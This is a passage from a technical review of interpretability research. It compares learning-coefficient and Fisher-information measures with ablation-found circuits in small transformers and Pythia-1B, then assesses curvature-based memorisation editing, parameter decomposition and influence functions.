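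Measuring over a limited range of t can give a misleading estimate, just as sampling over a limited range of excess loss can. The model (w³ + 0.001w)x has derivative 0.001x at w = 0, so it is regular there and its learning coefficient is ½. But the slope between w = 1 and w = 0.1 is about 3.97, which suggests 1/6. Shirodkar distinguishes sloppy directions, whose Fisher values are small but not zero, from dead ones. With finite precision, we may not get close enough to a suspected singular point to tell which we have.

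Continuous symmetries cause another difficulty, because the Fisher value along them is zero everywhere and so has no rate of decay. Shirodkar removes these symmetries by treating equivalent weights as one point. The results about training then require an optimiser that treats equivalent weights in the same way. Adam, which is widely used, does not, so Shirodkar constructs a variant that does. The method for deep networks also relies on the K-FAC approximation and requires the dead direction to align across layers.

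In numerical tests on three controlled families of models, the measured slopes gave the predicted values of 1/(2k). Shirodkar also used the proof checker Lean to verify fourteen results at their stated scope and the others for specific models. These checks support the mathematics, but they don't show whether a trained language model satisfies the assumptions. A direct comparison with exact LLCs in large deep linear networks, like the one for samplers, would be a more demanding test.

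## Do Fisher information and degeneracy track the circuits found by intervention?

Researchers normally test a proposed circuit by ablating or altering its components, while Fisher information and the LLC measure how small changes to the weights affect the model's outputs or loss. If these measures agree with the intervention results, we could use them to find circuits, or to see when circuits form during training, without designing new interventions for every task.

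### Stages of learning in small transformers

Much of the early evidence comes from one small language model, which Wang and Murfet (2026) also use in *Patterning*. It has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs and 3 million weights, and was trained on ordinary text for 50,000 steps.

The best-understood mechanism in this model is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose "the cat" appeared earlier and the model has just reached another "the". A head in the first layer has already added information about the preceding word to each word's activations. A head in the second layer uses that information to find the word that followed the earlier "the" and raises the probability of "cat". Researchers can recognise both kinds of head by where they attend, without estimating an LLC.

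Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of the whole model throughout training in *Loss landscape degeneracy and stagewise development in transformers* (2025). They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. The stages matched changes in behaviour. The model first learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and then formed the two parts of the induction circuit. In a companion paper, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the refined LLC of each head by varying only that head's weights, and found that the curves over training separated heads with different roles. Separate tests had established those roles, so the comparison was not circular, but it covered only 16 heads.

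*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports a similar pattern in an agent that searches a grid for cheese. In about a third of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition between these behaviors, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose.

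An estimate for the whole network can show that something changed, but not which component. Watanabe's theory describes posteriors, and the reinforcement learning paper calls its link to stages in gradient-based training conjectural.

### Which inputs depend on the same weights?

Susceptibilities connect individual components to individual pieces of text. To calculate one, we sample weights near the trained ones, moving only the component C. Let φ be the resulting rise in the average loss L, and let ℓ be the loss on one word in one context. The susceptibility of C for that word is

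χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

A word's susceptibility for a head is negative if the weight changes that do the most overall damage hurt the model's prediction of that word more than average. In the small language model, each word has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and the model relies on the heads in similar ways to predict words with similar values. Wang and Murfet describe earlier work which found that the second principal component of these values (the second-largest pattern of variation) contrasts repeated phrases with word endings, and the induction circuit with the rest of the model. It pairs repeated phrases with the induction circuit.

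A related method, from *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025), calculates the covariance between the losses on two inputs as the weights vary. A large covariance means that the same weight changes affect the losses on both inputs.

For a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97, with different input symbols for each task, the loss kernel's covariances between an addition and a division were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. For an image classifier, the loss kernel on 10,000 photographs separated animals from objects and, within the animals, formed separate groups for dogs, birds and insects.

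These groupings are sensible, but neither experiment compares them with a known circuit. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the arithmetic model well enough to say whether it uses separate mechanisms for its two tasks. If it did, the covariance would be zero, but zero covariance does not imply separate mechanisms. For example, if the losses on two inputs are (u + v)² and (u − v)², the total loss is 2u² + 2v², so sampling gives u and v independent normal distributions with equal variance. The sum u + v is then independent of the difference u − v, so the two losses have zero covariance even though each depends on both weights.

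### Changing the data to change the solution

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in reverse, to choose training data that should produce a desired internal structure. χ is now the matrix of susceptibilities for all components and examples, and μ is the vector of the components' average rises in loss. Changing the examples' weights in the training data by dh changes μ by about χ dh, up to a constant factor. For a desired change dμ, the smallest suitable change in the data is χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ.

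Their first experiment targets the induction circuit. They retrained the small language model with the loss on the relevant words multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random seeds for each. With a factor of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With factors of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and attended more strongly to the earlier text. The unmodified models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a factor of 4 often had three.

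This is causal evidence that the susceptibilities picked out words that matter for the circuit. But removing the words that encourage induction would probably prevent induction no matter what method found them, and a simple search for repeated word pairs might select many of the same words.

The second experiment is more demanding because two different rules fit the training data perfectly. The networks classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested, but the training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network can therefore fit the training data either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts, and its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

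If two solutions have equal loss, Watanabe's free-energy formula makes the one with the lower LLC more probable, by a factor of roughly n to the power of the difference. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 1, that is a factor of 1,000. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks and looked for examples that distinguish the two solutions. They then added more of two types, both of which either rule rejects:

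- **Almost nested:** correctly nested strings with two extra closing parentheses, such as "(())))".
- **Almost equal:** strings with two extra parentheses of one kind, in which closing parentheses mostly come too early, such as "))(())".

They trained 100 networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings | Change in LLC estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
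| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 | Rose for nesting solutions, hardly changed for counting solutions |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 | Fell for both, and more for nesting solutions |

High accuracy means that the network checks the nesting. The almost-nested strings eliminated the nesting solution in all 100 networks, as Wang and Murfet had predicted. The almost-equal strings were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution but lowered it instead. They lowered the LLC of the nesting solution further, so the relative LLCs still predicted the direction of the shift.

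Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a first-order prediction. Another possible reason is that a susceptibility is not exactly the rate at which the LLC estimate changes. When the data change, the susceptibility still measures the rise in the original loss, whereas the new LLC estimate uses the loss on the new data. For example, if a model has a single weight, its loss has curvature 1, and nβ = γ = 100, then replacing 10% of the data with examples of curvature 3 raises the average curvature to 1.2 and brings the sampled values of the weight closer together. The average rise in the original loss falls from 0.0025 to 0.0023, so the susceptibility is negative, but the LLC estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.27.

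The experiment still shows that measurements on trained networks can identify data that change which rule later networks learn. It doesn't establish that the LLC caused the change, because new data also alter the gradients throughout training. The argument assumes that training favours the same solutions as the posterior, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

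The most detailed comparison of weight-space geometry with a circuit is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun. They studied the public language model Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints, from initialisation to the end of training. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

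The task was to complete strings of nested brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". A simple algorithm solves this by keeping a stack, which lists the open brackets with the most recent on top. Researchers therefore know the correct value of every intermediate quantity in the algorithm.

Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. With four bracket types, it gave the correct closing bracket the highest probability at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

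Ji, Wang and Sun identified the circuit without using geometry. They ablated each component, restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct bracket, and traced the effects of individual components along particular paths. This led them to a circuit of 26 components:

| Step | Components |
|---|---|
| Represent the current bracket | The first layer's MLP and all eight of its heads |
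| Update the stack | Five MLPs and three heads |
| Find the type of the most recent open bracket | Five heads |
| Convert that type into a closing bracket | One MLP |
| Adjust the final prediction | Three MLPs |

They then tested the circuit on new strings. Removing 24 directions that represent the stack from the components that update it lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the stack directions matter, but the account is incomplete, because restricting 24 components to the directions they had identified kept only 76% of the model's preference for the correct bracket.

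### Why should geometry and ablation agree?

Both descriptions depend on the same map from a component's weights to the model's predictions on fixed inputs. Every change to those weights is equivalent to an intervention on the component's output, because we could keep the original weights, add the resulting change in output directly, and get exactly the same predictions.

We can zero-ablate a component by setting its output weights to zero. This is a large change to the weights in one direction, while the Fisher matrix describes the effects of small changes in every direction. A summary of the whole matrix may therefore rank components differently from ablation.

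Ji, Wang and Sun compare ablation with four geometric measures. A model with one weight θ, whose output has mean sθ and variance 1, shows how they differ. If the trained value of θ is 1, changing θ gives a KL divergence from the trained model of ½s²(θ − 1)². Ablation sets θ to 0, which gives ½s².

| Measure | What it records | Value in the one-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | Average KL divergence from small random changes to all the component's weights, relative to the size of the noise | ½s² |
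| Gain Fisher | Curvature of the KL divergence as we scale the component's whole output up or down | s² |
| Large-temperature count | Number of directions with curvature above a threshold, each contributing about ½ | About ½ if s² is well above the threshold |
| Quartic coefficient | How much faster or slower the KL divergence rises than a quadratic | 0 |

The "Fisher trace" here is half the ordinary trace. Weight changes are measured relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix at the end of training. The count is the quadratic formula for the LLC estimate, evaluated at a very large inverse temperature (the paper omits "inverse" from the name). In the example, raising s from 1 to 10 multiplies the ablation effect by 100 but barely changes the count.

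Suppose a weight change u produces a KL divergence of ½u² + u⁴, where the Fisher matrix gives the first term and the quartic coefficient gives the second. If u is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the first term averages 0.005 and the quartic term adds 0.0003.

The researchers made these measurements within a region where the predictions hardly change, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. Within this region, the quadratic approximation based on the Fisher matrix closely matched the measured KL divergence. When the typical weight moved by 10% of its size, the average KL divergence differed from the approximation by a median of 0.65%.

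The count also never converged. It grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in the inverse temperature, and faster beyond the range used in the comparison. The spectrum has no gap between directions that matter and those that don't, so the study cannot give an exact learning coefficient for any component. The study mainly tests Fisher information and provides little evidence about singular degeneracy.

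### What happened during training?

Throughout training, Ji, Wang and Sun tracked each component's geometric measures and the KL divergence caused by zero-ablating it. They compared changes in each measure between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the KL divergence by rank, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. For measures other than the Fisher trace, they also controlled for the trace.

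| Change in | Correlation with change in ablation effect, all components | Circuit components only | Correlation with the model-wide median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | 0.02 | – |

These are medians over components, and the correlation for the Fisher trace was positive in 97% of components. When the researchers repeated the measurements for 33 components on an independent set of bracket strings, the median was 0.55 on both sets. But a component's Fisher trace correlated almost as strongly with the median ablation effect of the whole model (0.50) as with the component's own ablation effect (0.51), so much of the agreement comes from a trend that all the components share. Some of it is specific to individual components, since replacing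 a component's ablation curve with that of another component chosen at random lowered the correlation to 0.26.

The Fisher trace of a component can also change when its own weights do not. In the network w₃w₂w₁x, the Fisher value for w₂ is w₃²w₁²E[x²], so doubling w₁ quadruples it. The researchers measured this by building hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from another. Changes to the component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change in its Fisher trace, changes to earlier parts of the network for 35%, and changes to later parts for 44%. Late in training, the traces rose because of changes in earlier layers, while changes in the components' own weights would typically have lowered them. A rising trace is therefore poor evidence that a component is itself learning something new.

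The gain Fisher has a correlation of 0.97 with the ablation effect because the two measure nearly the same thing. Scaling an output by 1 + g with g = −1 sets it to zero, which is zero-ablation. If the KL divergence is roughly quadratic in g, the predicted ablation effect is half the value of the gain Fisher. Once the researchers controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation (0.07 for changes).

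Ji, Wang and Sun present the gain Fisher as a measure that needs no replacement value, whereas ablation requires choosing one, such as zero or an average. The gain Fisher avoids ablation's large step, but scaling down a component's output still moves it towards zero. A small step towards the component's average output would give a different measure.

The count barely tracked importance among the circuit components (0.09), although it did better among the other 118 (0.47). A possible explanation, based on the one-weight model, is that more important circuit components have larger effects along directions that the data already constrain. This corresponds to a larger s, which raises the ablation effect and the Fisher trace but not the count. The LLC has the same limitation in principle, because it describes how the volume of good weights shrinks rather than how much damage an ablation does.

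### When sampling destroys the predictions

Ji, Wang and Sun also estimated the LLC with SGLD, the usual sampler, and argue that such estimates in Pythia-1B do not describe the loss landscape near the trained model. In their large sweep over components, the sampler's noise was about 100,000 times stronger than the effect of the loss gradient. In a sample of runs, the distance between the final and trained weights was typically nearly five times the norm of the trained weights.

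At the final checkpoint, sampling all the weights raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the model retained little of what it had learned.

This can produce a misleading curve during training. The estimate depends on how far the sampled loss is above the trained loss. If sampling always ruins the predictions to a similar degree, the sampled loss stays roughly constant, and the gap grows just because the trained loss falls. Across all checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with the trained loss, though the relationship was weaker after step 2,000. Any study that reports a rising LLC estimate alongside a falling loss needs to rule out this explanation, for instance by checking the loss of the sampled networks.

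With more standard settings (γ = 100 and nβ = 636), none of the 48 sampling runs stayed in the region where predictions are preserved. Most of the estimates were negative because the sampler also trained the model on the bracket strings. Keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size would need γ of about 700,000, but then the loss would hardly affect the sampling.

The SGLD estimates correlated more strongly with the quartic coefficient (0.50) than with the Fisher trace (−0.07), which suggests that they mostly reflect how the loss behaves far from the trained weights. A component's quartic coefficient did not tend to be larger at checkpoints where ablating the component had a larger effect. The median correlation within components was −0.24 after similar adjustments.

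The researchers instead draw small random weight changes, discard those that alter the predictions too much, and weight the rest by their loss. This keeps the measurement local, but at low inverse temperatures the loss hardly affects the weighting either, and the LLC estimate becomes a multiple of the Fisher trace. Their criticism applies directly to these settings in Pythia-1B, but it doesn't show that estimates in the much smaller language model are wrong.

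### Ranking the components of the final model

At the final checkpoint, the researchers estimated the LLC with a slower sampler that corrects its own errors. These estimates ranked the 144 components similarly to zero-ablation, with a correlation of 0.64 overall, 0.80 among MLPs and 0.51 among attention heads. The estimates also had a correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so their agreement with zero-ablation again reflects ordinary curvature.

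The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and among attention heads it was −0.18. The natural sample contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one. The circuit also seems to matter less in natural text, where removing the three directions that represent the answer lowered accuracy only from 84% to 77%, compared with a drop from 60% to 34% on synthetic strings. The correlation was still only 0.19 when the researchers used a smaller intervention, reducing each output by 1%.

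The units of the weights affected the result just as much:

| How the sampler moves the weights | Synthetic brackets | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the typical size of each weight matrix | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| By the same absolute amount everywhere | 0.86 | 0.56 |

As we saw with rescaled ReLU networks, the trace depends on how we measure distance in weight space. Its agreement with ablation therefore depends on the component, the input distribution and the choice of units. It would be wrong to quote 0.86 as the method's success, or 0.16 as its failure, without stating the units.

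### Components that can replace one another

Ablating components one at a time can miss a function that several of them share. At step 32,000 of Pythia-1B's training, ablating all eight heads in the first layer together lowered the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, while the effects of ablating each one alone added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the sum was 1.33, so the heads had become much less interchangeable.

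Adding up the heads' Fisher traces did not reveal the function the heads shared. Changes in the sum correlated at 0.71 with the summed effects of ablating the heads separately, but at only 0.03 with the effect of ablating them together.

A small model shows why local measurements of single components fail here. Its output is a + b − ab, with both weights equal to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. The derivative with respect to each weight is also zero, so the Fisher matrix does not show that the pair matters. If u and v are the changes in a and b, the output changes by −uv. The excess loss is therefore proportional to u²v², as it is for the two-weight tanh network near the origin, and the joint learning coefficient is ½.

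In Pythia-1B, the joint LLC estimate for the eight heads was 3.90 at the end of training, 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates. This shows that some weight changes in one head can compensate for changes in another. But ablating the heads together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate ablation effects, so ablation and the LLC do not measure the same kind of interaction.

Ji, Wang and Sun also measured pairs of components directly, by scaling both outputs together and isolating the part of the response that neither component could produce alone. On three new batches of strings, this measure correlated at 0.14 to 0.16 with the interaction between ablating the two components for 43 pairs chosen from the circuit, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The difference was repeatable but small, and 28 of the 43 pairs came from the eight first-layer heads.

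### Could these measurements confirm a circuit?

The Fisher trace tracked ablation effects almost as well for components outside the bracket circuit (0.49) as for those inside it (0.56), so we can't use agreement between the two to identify which components belong to the circuit. We also can't use it to determine what a component computes, because two components can have the same Fisher trace and ablation effect while representing different information. The study covered only one model on one synthetic task, so we don't know whether the same relationships would appear elsewhere.

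The Pythia-1B study also tested how weight changes relate to the information that a component carries. The researchers sampled weight changes for a layer-14 head that helps find the required bracket type, then kept only the part of the resulting output change that lay in the three answer directions. This part produced 67% as much KL divergence as the full change, compared with 3–4% for random 94-dimensional subspaces. The head's sensitivity to its weights therefore mostly concerned the bracket answer, consistent with its assigned role.

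The same test gave a less clear result for the layer-11 MLP that converts a bracket type into a closing bracket. The three answer directions gave 9%, about the same as random subspaces of 166 dimensions. On natural text, the figure fell to 5% for the head and 0.4% for the MLP.

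## Which interpretability methods rely on curvature, and how well do they work?

Researchers use curvature to choose which parts of a weight matrix to remove, to find simpler descriptions of a network's layers, and to estimate how individual training examples affected its predictions. How well each method works depends heavily on how it handles directions of low curvature.

### Removing the low-curvature parts of a weight matrix

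Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use K-FAC to separate text that a language model has memorised word for word from its more general abilities. For a weight matrix W, let A and G be K-FAC's small matrices for the activations and the gradients. The method has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) through the model to compute A and G.
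2. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues qⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues pᵢ.
3. Write W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The estimated curvature for each component is pᵢqⱼ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to the MLPs in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and kept 60% of the curvature. They tested it on training passages that the original model could continue exactly for 48 tokens, and on famous quotations that it could complete. They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. The other removes the components of a matrix with the smallest singular values and needs no data or curvature.

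| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Low curvature removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit suppressed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet, which was not trained on them. But removing small singular values worked about as well, so these results are weak evidence that curvature itself matters. The smaller OLMo-2 1B provides better evidence, because it still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit, at similar perplexity. The paper's claim that the curvature edit gives lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet holds only for the 7B model. In the 1B model, perplexity was 26.5 after the curvature edit and 25.4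 after BalancedSubnet.

Curvature helped more clearly in an image transformer that the researchers trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the curvature-based edit, the network reproduced 81.6% of these random labels, and afterwards it reproduced 3.5%. It then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The singular-value edit removed just as many memorised labels, but the network then gave the true label for only 58.9% of the randomly labelled images and reached only 67.8% accuracy on new ones.

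The curvature calculation needs no examples of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues used such examples to choose which layers to edit. They don't claim that the edit erases memories. When they shifted the position of the prompt, the average length of memorised text the edited model reproduced rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

### What else did the edit remove?

The edit also damaged some of the model's other abilities:

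| Task for OLMo-2 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| School maths problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |

In one maths problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% relative to the original model on naming a company's chief executive, but hardly changed on naming a country's largest city.

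Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on directions in weight space that few inputs use. They can't tell whether the edit removed memorised sums or a precise mechanism for calculating them.

These losses are possible because a component that matters only on rare inputs can have a low average curvature. A component with curvature 100 on one input in 1,000 and none on the rest has an average curvature of only 0.1, so the edit removes it before an equally large component with curvature 1 on every input. But on the inputs that use it, removing it does 100 times as much damage. Averaging also explains why earlier studies found high curvature at individual memorised examples, while Merullo and colleagues find memorised text in directions of low average curvature. They write that the sharp directions of different examples largely cancel in the average, but Fisher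 values are never negative, so averaging can only dilute them.

The ranking also ignores the size of each component. To second order, removing a component raises the loss by about ½pᵢqⱼCᵢⱼ². Removing a component with curvature 0.01 and size 10 therefore raises the loss about 100 times as much as removing one with curvature 1 and size 0.1, but the edit removes the low-curvature component first.

Rescaling the network can change the ranking as well. Each OLMo-2 neuron multiplies a linear "up" projection by a gate, and a "down" projection then transforms the result. Multiplying a neuron's up weights by 10 and dividing its down weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but reduces the curvature for the up weights by a factor of 100. Two models that compute the same function could therefore lose different abilities under the same edit.

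### Sources of degeneracy inside a network

Other researchers use degeneracy to simplify the description of a network without changing what it computes. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that free directions in the weights hide a network's structure. They identify three sources of this freedom on a given dataset:

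- **Redundant activations.** If one neuron's output is always the sum of two others, each neuron in the next layer can shift weight between them without changing its input. If the next layer has 100 neurons, this gives 100 free dimensions.
- **Redundant gradients.** If the output is insensitive to some direction in a layer, the weights that write to that direction have no first-order effect. They may still have higher-order effects.
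- **Synchronised neurons.** ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs act together as a linear map, so we can change their basis. A group of k such neurons has up to k² free dimensions, of which ordinary rescaling accounts for k. The pair of always-on neurons described earlier is a special case.

Attention heads can also be synchronised, meaning that they always attend to the same words. Two synchronised heads of width 64 can exchange value information, which adds up to 2 × 64² = 8,192 free dimensions.

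These freedoms may disappear on new data, because neurons that switch on together for every training example may not do so for other inputs. They are also only approximate in real networks, so they usually reflect weak sensitivity. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose measuring the learning coefficient at a chosen excess loss ε rather than in the limit as ε goes to zero. For example, if the excess loss is c²w² + w⁴ with a small c, the volume exponent is about ¼ for large ε and ½ for small ε. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the exponent changes when ε is around c⁴, although the paper states c^(1/4). How to choose ε in a real network is an open question.

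### A basis without the redundant directions

Bushnaq and colleagues remove redundant activations and gradients by describing each layer in new coordinates, called the interaction basis. They first rotate and rescale the activations to make them uncorrelated and equally large, dropping any direction in which the activations don't vary. They then rotate again to line up the coordinates with the directions that most affect the output, and drop any direction that has no effect.

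Suppose a layer's three neurons output u, v and u + v, where u and v vary independently, and later layers use only u. Principal component analysis (PCA), which is based only on how the activations vary, keeps two directions, while the interaction basis keeps only u. An invertible change of basis in the layer doesn't change the interaction basis's result, apart from signs, unless two directions have equal effects.

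Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that measures each direction's effect on the next layer. They compared it with PCA on three kinds of network:

- **Addition modulo 113.** Researchers know that small transformers solve this task by combining waves of a few frequencies. Across five networks, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant directions under PCA and 3 under the new basis. However, the new directions did not correspond to single frequencies more consistently than those from PCA.
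- **Small image classifiers.** The new basis needed fewer connections between layers to preserve accuracy. It also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions.
- **GPT-2 small.** With either basis, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the connections while raising the loss by less than 0.1. The new directions were no easier to interpret than those from PCA, and the only clear ones tracked a word's position in the text.

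They conclude that the method in its current form does not work for large language models. One likely reason is that a basis has at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. A language model may represent many more features than that by letting features that rarely occur together share directions (superposition). Dropping unused directions can't separate features that overlap in the directions that remain.

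### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition allows more components than dimensions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that writes a network's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network uses only a few of them on each input. Shrinking a component that the network doesn't use on a given input leaves the output for that input unchanged, so the component is a free direction in weight space for that input, even if it matters for others.

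*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces the compute the method requires by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. It trains a second network to predict which pieces are necessary for each input, and checks the predictions by randomly ablating the other pieces. These ablations replace the local approximation of curvature with large changes to the weights.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report that these methods recover the known mechanisms of toy networks, even when those mechanisms are in superposition or don't line up with individual neurons or layers. They then extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

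They require the output to stay nearly the same when we shrink or remove the unneeded components in any combination. Without this condition, we could invent a separate component for every training example, label it as the only one that example needs, and reproduce every output without learning anything about the network. They enforce the condition with random ablations and by using gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combinations.

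The decomposition of the language model has about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 are needed at each position in the text. The loss depends on how the researchers treat the other pieces:

| Model | Loss | Share of the original training compute that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces randomly shrunk | 2.84 | 27% |
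| Only pieces with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so even these seemingly small increases in loss mean that the pieces labelled as needed leave out much of what the model learned later.

Removing pieces that seem unnecessary can ruin the predictions if a search finds a damaging combination. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue against demanding complete robustness, because a search can add up tiny interference from many pieces. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they believe a better decomposition could achieve substantially more.

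They also compared the method with transcoders, which replace each MLP with a simpler function that uses few features at a time. With each method's usual training objective, parameter decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives, although parameter decomposition gave more consistent results across test procedures. In a separate test, they edited one piece by hand and changed the model's emoticon predictions as intended. This is good evidence for their interpretation of that piece, but it provides little evidence about the other 10,000.

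### Are the decompositions unique?

A matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways because the basis can be chosen freely, as it can for the value and output matrices of an attention head. Parameter decomposition therefore relies on additional conditions, such as using few pieces per input, to select one split.

In practice, those conditions don't select a unique decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the language model with different random seeds and matched each piece to the most similar piece from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces and 1 for identical directions. The output and input vectors that make up the pieces averaged 0.48 and 0.52, respectively. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations were more consistent, at 0.81.

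The runs may differ because optimisation was poor or because many decompositions are equally good. Bushnaq and colleagues think the second explanation is quite possible, and they value faithfulness to the network's computation more than agreement between runs.

A toy network shows that the answer can depend on how simplicity is defined. It has 64 circuits in groups of eight, and only one circuit is active at a time. The eight circuits in a group still add up to a rank-one piece, and each input still needs just one piece, so the original conditions don't favour 64 pieces over eight. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequently used pieces to encourage the finer split, but they aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

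### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a prediction, without retraining the network. Suppose the trained weights minimise the average loss over n examples, and H is the Hessian there. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one training example, and t the gradient of the loss on a test example. Removing the training example moves the minimum by about H⁻¹g/n, so the test loss changes by about

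tᵀH⁻¹g / n

Along each eigenvector of H, this formula multiplies the two gradients and divides by the eigenvalue. If any eigenvalue is zero, H has no inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues, because researchers often stop training before the weights reach a minimum. Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, and add a damping constant d to each of its eigenvalues.

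The three kinds of looseness affect the formula differently. A continuous symmetry causes little trouble by itself, because the gradients have no component along it and we can set that direction's contribution to zero. At a singular point, such as one where a neuron is unused, the neuron's incoming weights also have zero gradient, but removing an example may bring the neuron into use, and the formula doesn't capture any resulting change in those weights. Weak sensitivity causes a more common problem, because dividing by a tiny eigenvalue can turn a small gradient into a very large influence estimate.

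Damping limits this effect, but it can also reverse the ranking of the training examples. Take two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, and a test gradient of (1, 0.1). Training example A has gradient (1, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 0.1). Leaving out the factor 1/n, their estimated influences are:

| Damping d | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
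| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Published studies use values within this range. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) added 0.001 after finding a singular Hessian, and *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) used 0.01. In the example, B is more influential than A at 0.001, but A is more influential at 0.01.

Damping also makes the estimated influences depend on how the weights are scaled, as with Riemannian sharpness, so two networks that compute the same function can give different estimates.

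### Do the estimates match retraining?

The direct test of an influence estimate is to remove the training example, retrain the network and compare the change in test loss with the estimate. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could improve them. Its experiment with the exact Hessian avoided errors from approximating the inverse, but it compared the estimates for the top 16.6% of training examples on only one test example, the one with the highest loss, which may not be typical.

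Retraining is also an imperfect standard. Removing one example out of 50,000 changes the average loss very little, while small differences in training can lead a network to quite different weights. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* suggests that the validation procedures may cause some of the apparent errors.

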